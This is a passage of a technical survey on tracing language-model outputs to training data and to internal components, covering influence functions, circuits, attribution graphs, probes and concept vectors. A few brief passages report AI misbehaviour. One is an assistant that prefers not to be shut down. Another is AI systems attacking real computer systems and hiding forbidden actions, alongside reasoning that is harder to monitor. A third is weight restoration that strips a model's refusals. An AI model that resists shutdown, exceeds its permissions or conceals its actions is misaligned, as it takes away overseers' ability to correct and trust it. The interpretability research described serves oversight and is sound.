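A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers of a network separately and represents each layer's Hessian by two much smaller matrices. The method worked on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

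Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's answer when it was asked to consent to being shut down. The assistant had said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. But they also found that training text lost almost all its influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

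Nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to check these results. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the adjustment Bae and colleagues described, but left open how well that adjustment reflects real training. They also searched only part of the training data, considered only some of the parameters, and studied the model as it was before fine-tuning, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the answer. The science-fiction passage is a plausible source of the answer, but its plausibility doesn't establish that the attribution is faithful.

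Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and got poor results in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

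Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measure how training on the output affects the model's loss on each training passage, instead of the reverse. They train one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, and score each passage by how much its loss differs between the copies. The influence function gives some reason to expect this to work, because if f is the loss on the output, the formula gives the same number when the output and the training example are swapped.

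The evidence so far is small in scale. Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on literary texts and had it generate four passages. They then removed the training passages that their method ranked highest and retrained the model. This raised the loss on the generated text more than removing passages chosen by BM25 or two other methods. But their method's score ignores the sign of a passage's effect, so a high rank doesn't show whether the passage made the output more or less likely.

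### Removing a pattern and looking for it again

Most studies of language models inspect the top-ranked passages and judge whether they look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, wanted to know in advance what the scores ought to find. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and proceeded in three steps:

1. Pick a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filter out the training sentences that contain it.
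2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. Keep only the test cases that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Score training sentences for the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences are ones that the filter had caught.

Each test case paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, so that influences common to both would cancel out.

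Removing a pattern affected what the models learned. For words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to remove. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training data fell by only three or four percentage points, leaving 52 usable facts in the main dataset and 261 in a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

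Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways of approximating the Hessian. For the largest models, the table shows the best share of the top ten sentences that any of the three methods achieved.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Target sentences in the top ten | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Worse |
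| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About equal |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main dataset | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind of pair | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did worst. This suggests that correcting for curvature is worth the extra computation, even when the correction is approximate.

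A low percentage doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the model may also have learned the pattern from other sentences. "The boy hurt his knee" connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun, even though it contains no reflexive. Many of the unexpected sentences contained partial clues like this. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that a filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, so some of these indirect examples do seem to matter.

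The results for facts are less reassuring. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22% of the top sentences, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

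The two versions of the sentence differ in one word, so BM25, a keyword search, probably got its perfect score on reflexives just by finding sentences containing "himself". It can do that without the model, so the test measures whether a method finds sentences of the right kind, not how much each one contributed. The study also used one type of model and one training run per dataset size, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

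### Why keyword search is hard to beat

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to avoid the difficulty of removing real ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The model could only have learned these values from the documents, so the correct sources were known exactly.

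TRAK recovered about 90% of the correct documents when one document described each function, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

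∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the finished model predicts the key token in a document with probability 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. The many tokens that don't state the fact then outweigh the few that do. In one of the hardest settings, plain gradient similarity recovered 1% of the correct documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

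Log-odds also helped in a deletion test. On a separate set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured the drop in accuracy. The largest removal lowered accuracy by 8% with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% with log-odds. This is better evidence than a good retrieval score because removing the documents changed the model. The advantage of log-odds is a little odd, since the model was trained to minimise the usual loss. One possible reason is that a token the finished model predicts easily may have had a large effect earlier in training, which a gradient taken at the end cannot show.

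Keyword search and influence scores are not interchangeable, even where both do well. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal activations, separate text-similarity models, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method agreed little overall, and the level of agreement varied by task. A similarity search takes little compute, but these results show that it can't simply replace an influence score. They don't establish which ranking is right.

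### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight. People who use these estimates usually want to make a larger change, such as deleting the example. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are different interventions, so evidence about one doesn't justify a claim about another.

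Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models by measuring how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much each should encourage or discourage this behaviour, and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. One example from the encouraging end asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the response said that no number could be given for a fictional character.

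Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, which were not reliably better than those from randomly chosen examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But the models changed a great deal when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the responses. The models declined more often after the responses were rewritten as refusals and less often after they were rewritten as answers, and both effects were larger than with random examples.

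The scores were therefore useful for deciding where to edit the data, but much less so for explaining what the original examples had done, because a rewritten response teaches the model something that the original did not. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the success of rewriting does not confirm the influence estimates.

The size of the unit of training data being scored also matters. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead penalised small groups of toxic tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Each document's score had combined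 toxic passages, common function words and stray tokens in harmless text.

### Credit and blame

Some people hope to use data attribution to pay authors when a model draws on their work, or to identify the data responsible for a harmful output. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that current attribution scores could lead to unfair payments and unwarranted blame, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in copyright cases for similar reasons. Better approximations would help, but even exact scores would not solve the whole problem.

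Payment for training data depends partly on how overlapping contributions are treated. Payments based on leave-one-out scores would give the two newspapers nothing, while payments based on Data Shapley would give them equal amounts. Both sets of scores describe the model correctly, so choosing between them is a decision about fairness. Payment also depends on whether the claim concerns one model or a way of training models, since an author's book might matter a great deal in one training run and hardly at all in another with a different random seed.

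MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly, but a novelist's books are not a random sample. They share a style and characters, so removing all of them may have effects that no test on random subsets would reveal. The most convincing evidence would come from retraining a model several times without the books, retraining it as often without the same amount of other fiction, and comparing the outputs. A developer could do this for a small model, but for the largest models it costs too much to do for each claim. A high influence score for one of those models is better treated as a reason to look at a document than as proof of its effect on the output.

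Proof that a text contributed to a model does not settle whether training on it was legal. Matlin and colleagues add that showing how much the text contributed never gives anyone permission to train on it.

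## Tracing an output to the model's internal parts and parameters

Training data affects an output only through the parameters that training produces. Those parameters and the input together determine every logit, but a printout of them, though complete, would be too long and too hard to interpret to explain the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta used in several studies below, has eight billion parameters, which would take about 250 years to read aloud at one per second. In the toy lending formula, the −0.9 means something by itself because it multiplies the number of late payments, but a weight inside a large network multiplies the activation of an unlabelled neuron, and the effect of the result depends on the other inputs to the next neurons.

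Researchers therefore look for a small number of components that account for a particular output, mostly by interfering with the model while it runs.

### Switching components off and swapping activations

Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The researcher has to choose that value, as with the baseline for an input feature.

Suppose a language model has read "The parents" and must choose between "are" and "is". A convenient output to explain is m, the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". One neuron has an activation h of 3 on this input, −1 on "The parent", and 1 on average over many sentences. If m = 1 + h when everything else stays fixed, the choice of replacement gives the neuron three different scores:

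| Replacement for the neuron's activation | h | m | Drop in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original run) | 3 | 4 | |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Its average over many sentences | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Its activation on "The parent" | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The last row is an example of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. The investigator runs the model on "The parent" and stores the neuron's activation, then runs it on "The parents" with the stored value in place of the neuron's own. Because the two inputs differ only in number, the result helps give a contrastive explanation of why the model produces "are" rather than "is". A neuron that merely helps the model produce a verb has much the same activation on both inputs, so patching it changes little, whereas ablating it by setting its activation to zero could damage the sentence in many ways at once.

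Patching takes one run of the model per component, which is slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. A gradient gives an approximate score for all of them in one backward pass:

score ≈ (h on the original input − h on the contrasting input) × ∂m/∂h

In this example, the score is (3 − (−1)) × 1 = 4, which equals the true drop because m is linear in h. When m is nonlinear, the score can fail in flat regions, as plain gradients do for input features. Averaging the gradient between the two activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs, reduces the problem but requires more backward passes.

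### When either of two units is enough

Now suppose the model has two units that detect plural subjects, and it ranks "are" above "is" if at least one of them is active. If h₁ and h₂ are 1 when their units are active and 0 otherwise, the output is h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂. Model B, which approved applicants who had at least one of two features, has the same formula.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
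| On | On | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

Both units are on for "The parents", and switching off either one alone doesn't change the output. Ablation and gradients therefore give both units a score of zero, as they did for model B's features.

Patching in the opposite direction finds them. If the investigator starts from "The parent", where both units are off, and copies in one unit's activation from "The parents", the output rises from 0 to 1. But this test misses units that only work together, so neither direction is enough by itself. If the model needed both units, as model A needed both features, turning on one alone would not change the output.

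The thorough solution is to test every combination of components. *Matryoshka attribution*, a 2026 paper on scoring a model's representations and weights, points out that this would require 2ⁿ runs for n components. For 100 neurons, that is about 10³⁰ runs.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard measures to test one. Let m(S) be the average output when the components in S work normally and every other component has its average activation. Then

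faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. (This is a different sense of completeness from scores adding up.) Completeness detects redundancy. In the example above, with zero as the ablated value, a circuit containing only unit 1 has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because unit 2 still produces the behaviour when unit 1 is ablated. Adding unit 2 to the circuit reduces completeness to 0.

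Much recent work builds circuits from the units of sparse autoencoders instead of from neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a large learned set. Researchers adopted it because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues suspected that neurons had not been tested fairly, and compared them with sparse autoencoder units in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. They used four sentence templates, such as "The athlete that the managers like", with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.

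Two changes closed the gap between neurons and learned units. The first was to use the activations of individual neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the output of a whole layer, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. The second was RelP, a better attribution method that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant fixed at its value for the current input. RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 such neurons at every token position.

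Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so its circuits need an extra term for whatever it failed to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret that term. The evidence from subject-verb agreement is narrow, though, because the sentences are simple and the output is a choice between two forms of one verb. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a broader case for studying neurons directly, arguing that most of them are understandable.

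### Attribution graphs

A list of 200 neurons shows where a computation happens but not in what order or to what end. An attribution graph tries to show the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known version at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons. Each of its units reads the vector at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the neurons at that layer and later ones. The training loss penalises reconstruction errors and also penalises having many active units.
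2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons. The result is a replacement model.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. Add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from one node to another is the first node's activation times the weight connecting them.
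5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
6. Label the remaining units by looking at texts that activate them, and group units with similar roles.
7. Change some of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

When the attention weights are fixed, everything between one unit and the next is linear, so the edges into a unit add up to its input. In an invented example, a unit that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from units for Texas, 0.8 from units for naming a capital, 0.3 directly from the token "Dallas" and 0.2 from error terms. The graph explains 2.3 of the total input of 2.5. The other 0.2 is a real contribution, but it is unexplained because error terms have no incoming edges.

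The replacement model of step 2 is a rough imitation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested such replacements on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. After the corrections in step 3, the outputs match exactly, but this is not evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues warn that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, and they rely on interventions to test it.

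Pruning the graph also loses part of the explanation. Around a hundred units are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people simplify it further by hand to make the readable diagrams in published papers.

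### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million units. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have reached this answer by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from similar sentences in its training data.

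The graph contained two routes to "Austin". In one, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other was a parallel shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the first route in the original model by pushing groups of units to a negative multiple of their usual activation:

- Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected the units for naming a capital. The model named the capitals of other states.
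- Suppressing the units for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
- Suppressing the Texas units and activating California units, which Lindsey and colleagues had found using a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing of these tests because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the right answer to a question about a different US state. A failure is weaker evidence, since negative activations may put a model in a condition it never reaches in normal use, and a damaged model can fail for many reasons. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger push, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into this part of the model.

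Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is trivial. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on units before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before seeing the results of the interventions.

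Researchers can also alter units to test when a model plans a word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Altering these units changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found units for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant units.

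"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

A graph with fixed attention weights shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the start of its acronym, "(N", which the model continued with "DAG". Their graph traced a path from each of the last three words to its initial, but "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention to the other words.

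### Doing it with neurons, and automatically

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, but the Dallas result doesn't seem to depend on one. Arora and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's neurons instead. They found small groups of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those groups. The two models thus appear to solve the problem in a similar way, even though the studies used different kinds of component.

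Reading the graphs is still slow, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it. For each neuron in a circuit, the system calculates which input tokens contributed to its activation and which output logits it raised or lowered. It groups neurons with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group. A second language model then predicts the profile from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

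On the state-capitals task, this allowed a direct comparison with labels people wrote for eight groups of neurons. The scores below are averages over the groups.

| What the description has to predict | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How the group affects the output logits | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison gives the automatic labels an advantage, because ADAG writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They appear as good as the human labels or better, but they did worse on some groups. For the inputs to the "say Austin" group, the human label scored 0.67 and the automatic one 0.44. A good score shows only that the description fits the profile. Testing whether the group has the described effect still requires an intervention.

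The same experiments raise doubts about the common practice of labelling neurons by hand from the few words before the point where a neuron is most active. After the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens no longer explained most of a neuron's activation, and the relevant text was often farther back.

### Learning which parts to keep

Gradient scores take little compute but are approximate, and testing combinations of components directly is impossible for large circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* proposes learning the scores by trial and error. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and replaces most of the activity of the others with activations from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original behaviour. Because k varies, the resulting ranking should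 work for circuits of any size.

The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests such methods on four language models with tasks like arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The runner-up scored 1.95. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. Higher scores rank better, even though a circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the reduced models give the right answer a much larger advantage than the full model does, presumably because the method has learned to drop components that work against that answer. A faithful explanation would include those components, because they are part of how the model produced its output.

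Faithfulness scores above 1 can hide scores below 1 at other circuit sizes, so the paper adds a measure called compactness, which counts how often the reduced model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. *Matryoshka attribution* also did well on this measure.

The method can also score weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions, and it refuses some requests. To find the weight changes responsible for the refusals, the researchers used the earlier model's weights as the baseline. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities. That 1% is still about 80 million weights, and the result doesn't rule out that restoring a different 1% would work equally well.

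### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to explain the weights themselves. It writes them as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few for any one input. If this works, each part is a mechanism that researchers can study and remove separately.

The difficulty is that a sum can be split in many ways. Take a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged. Its weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One way to split it is into a part that passes on the first number and a part that passes on the second:

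(1, 0; 0, 1) = (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1)

Another is into a part that passes on the two numbers' average and a part that passes on how far each number is from that average:

(1, 0; 0, 1) = (½, ½; ½, ½) + (½, −½; −½, ½)

Both splits are exact, and each has two equally simple parts. The weights alone do not determine which split describes what the network does, because that also depends on which parts the inputs use. For example, if the two numbers are always equal, the second split needs only its first part.

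Until recently, researchers could apply parameter decomposition only to toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends it to language models with a method called VPD, which can also divide attention layers into parts with separate functions. Transcoders don't break down attention layers, so VPD could help fill the gap in the acronym example. According to the paper, the method will probably need further improvement as researchers apply it to larger models and discover new problems.

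Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, directly address the lack of a unique answer. Their method decomposes weights and activations together, and links each part of the weights to the units of activation it reads or writes. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and used the parts they found to edit its behaviour. They also recovered mechanisms for a well-studied test in which a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name (Mary).

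### Several explanations of one network

Like weights, circuits may not be unique. The Rashomon effect concerns different models that fit the same data, but even a single fixed model may have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how often this happens. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation and count the ones that passed.

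The experiments tested two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. Several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation in any of the experiments.

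Each of the two redundant units reproduces the behaviour alone, so there can be more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Requiring completeness solves that case by putting both units into the circuit. It does not help with interpretation, because nothing about a unit itself shows what its activation means. For example, suppose an internal unit's activation is high only if both of its inputs are high. The unit computes "and" if "high" means yes, but it computes "or" if "high" means no, since its output is then yes whenever at least one input is yes.

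An explanation doesn't seem to have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits lead to the same predictions about every change an engineer might make, it hardly matters which one the engineer uses. But competing circuits often lead to different predictions. Someone who believes that unit 1 is the whole circuit will expect the behaviour to stop when unit 1 is off, but it will continue. Matching predictions also don't settle which route the model took, as in the Dallas example.

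Another reply is to require an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that does this. Cao and colleagues take a similar approach, because the parts of the weights must fit the activations as well as add up to the full weights. But the units of activation also come from training, and another training run might produce different ones, so some of the ambiguity may move to those units.

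Results from such tiny networks may not apply to language models. A logical function of two inputs has only four cases, which leaves room for many rival explanations, while a language model can be tested on any number of prompts. But a language model also has vastly more components from which to build a rival, and nobody can list all the possible rivals. The small experiments show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does, but they do not settle how serious this problem is in language models.

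*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters. A simple precaution is to run the same analysis on a random network and check whether the results are equally convincing, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps.

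### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these work together. Jack Lindsey, who led the Dallas study, announced on 3 December 2026 that this was no longer its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also trying to describe models at different levels of abstraction.

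Lindsey gives several reasons. One is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes methods that inspect activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led to a particular action, and finding out may not require a full account of the model.

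A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now and leave open whether full decomposition is possible. Other researchers are still pursuing full decomposition. VPD and the method of Cao and colleagues both appeared in the autumn of 2026, and Cammarata argues that the prospects for understanding networks from their own neurons and circuits may be far better than the field had feared.

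## Describing the model's computation in human concepts

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin" makes sense only because Lindsey and colleagues had labelled one group of units "Texas". Without the labels, a reader would see only some numbers raising or lowering others. A concept here means something the model computes, paired with a description of it that a person understands.

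An explanation in human concepts can misdescribe a value inside the model, or describe it correctly when the value doesn't affect the output. Suppose an engineer finds a value inside a bank's network that is high for many applicants in financial trouble, and labels it "financial distress". The label may be wrong because the value is high for anyone who has paid a bill late, including people who forgot while they were abroad. Or the label may be accurate, but the value may have no effect on the network's decision. The engineer has to check for both errors before telling an applicant that the bank's model refused the loan because of financial distress.

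### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The method flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, when researchers used it to ask whether a layer's activations revealed such things as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. It has four steps:

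1. Collect inputs and mark which ones have the concept, for example sentences with a plural subject.
2. Run the model on each input and record the activations h at a chosen layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the marks from the activations. A linear probe computes w·h + c and answers "plural" if the result is positive.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences kept out of its training.

High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Suppose a bank's network has a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b), where a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and b is 1 if the applicant owns a home. The output is 2a − 1, and the bank approves the loan if this is positive.

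| Job (a) | Home (b) | Output | Answer of a probe for home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Owner |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Not an owner |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Owner |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Not an owner |

A probe with w = (0, 1) and c = −½ is right about every applicant, yet changing b never changes the output.

One remedy is to erase whatever the probe found and see whether the output changes. This works if the probe has found b. But if the people who own homes in the probe's training data are exactly the people with jobs, a and b are indistinguishable in that data, and the probe may learn w = (1, 1). Erasing this direction turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 0) and reverses the bank's decision, so the network appears to rely on home ownership.

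Language models also contain information they don't appear to need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the property with up to about 80% accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic properties from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The drop in performance did not correlate significantly with how accurately a probe could detect each property.

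### Concept activation vectors

A method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, adds a test of use to the probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it so that people without expertise in machine learning could ask about any concept they could illustrate with examples. To test whether stripes matter to an image network's idea of a zebra, an investigator does the following:

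1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped pictures.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute S = ∇f·v, where f is the zebra logit and the gradient is with respect to the activations at that layer. S shows how fast the logit rises as the activations move in the "striped" direction.
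4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.
5. Repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. Reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the gradients for four zebra pictures are (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The values of S are 2.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The last step matters because even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector.

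In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. They also sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, and pinstripes came first. A vector represents whatever distinguishes the chosen examples from random pictures, which can be quite different from what its label suggests. For photographs of chief executives, the distinguishing feature may be suits.

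TCAV handles the simple version of the loan example correctly. The gradient of the output is (2, 0), so with v = (0, 1) the sensitivity to home ownership is zero for everyone. But if owning a home is correlated with having a job in the examples, v becomes (0.71, 0.71) and S is 1.41 for every applicant. The TCAV score is then 1, the maximum, even though home ownership doesn't affect the output. Repeating the training doesn't reveal the mistake if the examples contain the same correlation. The score also depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores as high as one with a large effect.

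### More concepts than neurons

Probes and TCAV can only find concepts that someone thinks to look for. Examining what each neuron responds to would avoid this limitation, but many neurons seem polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

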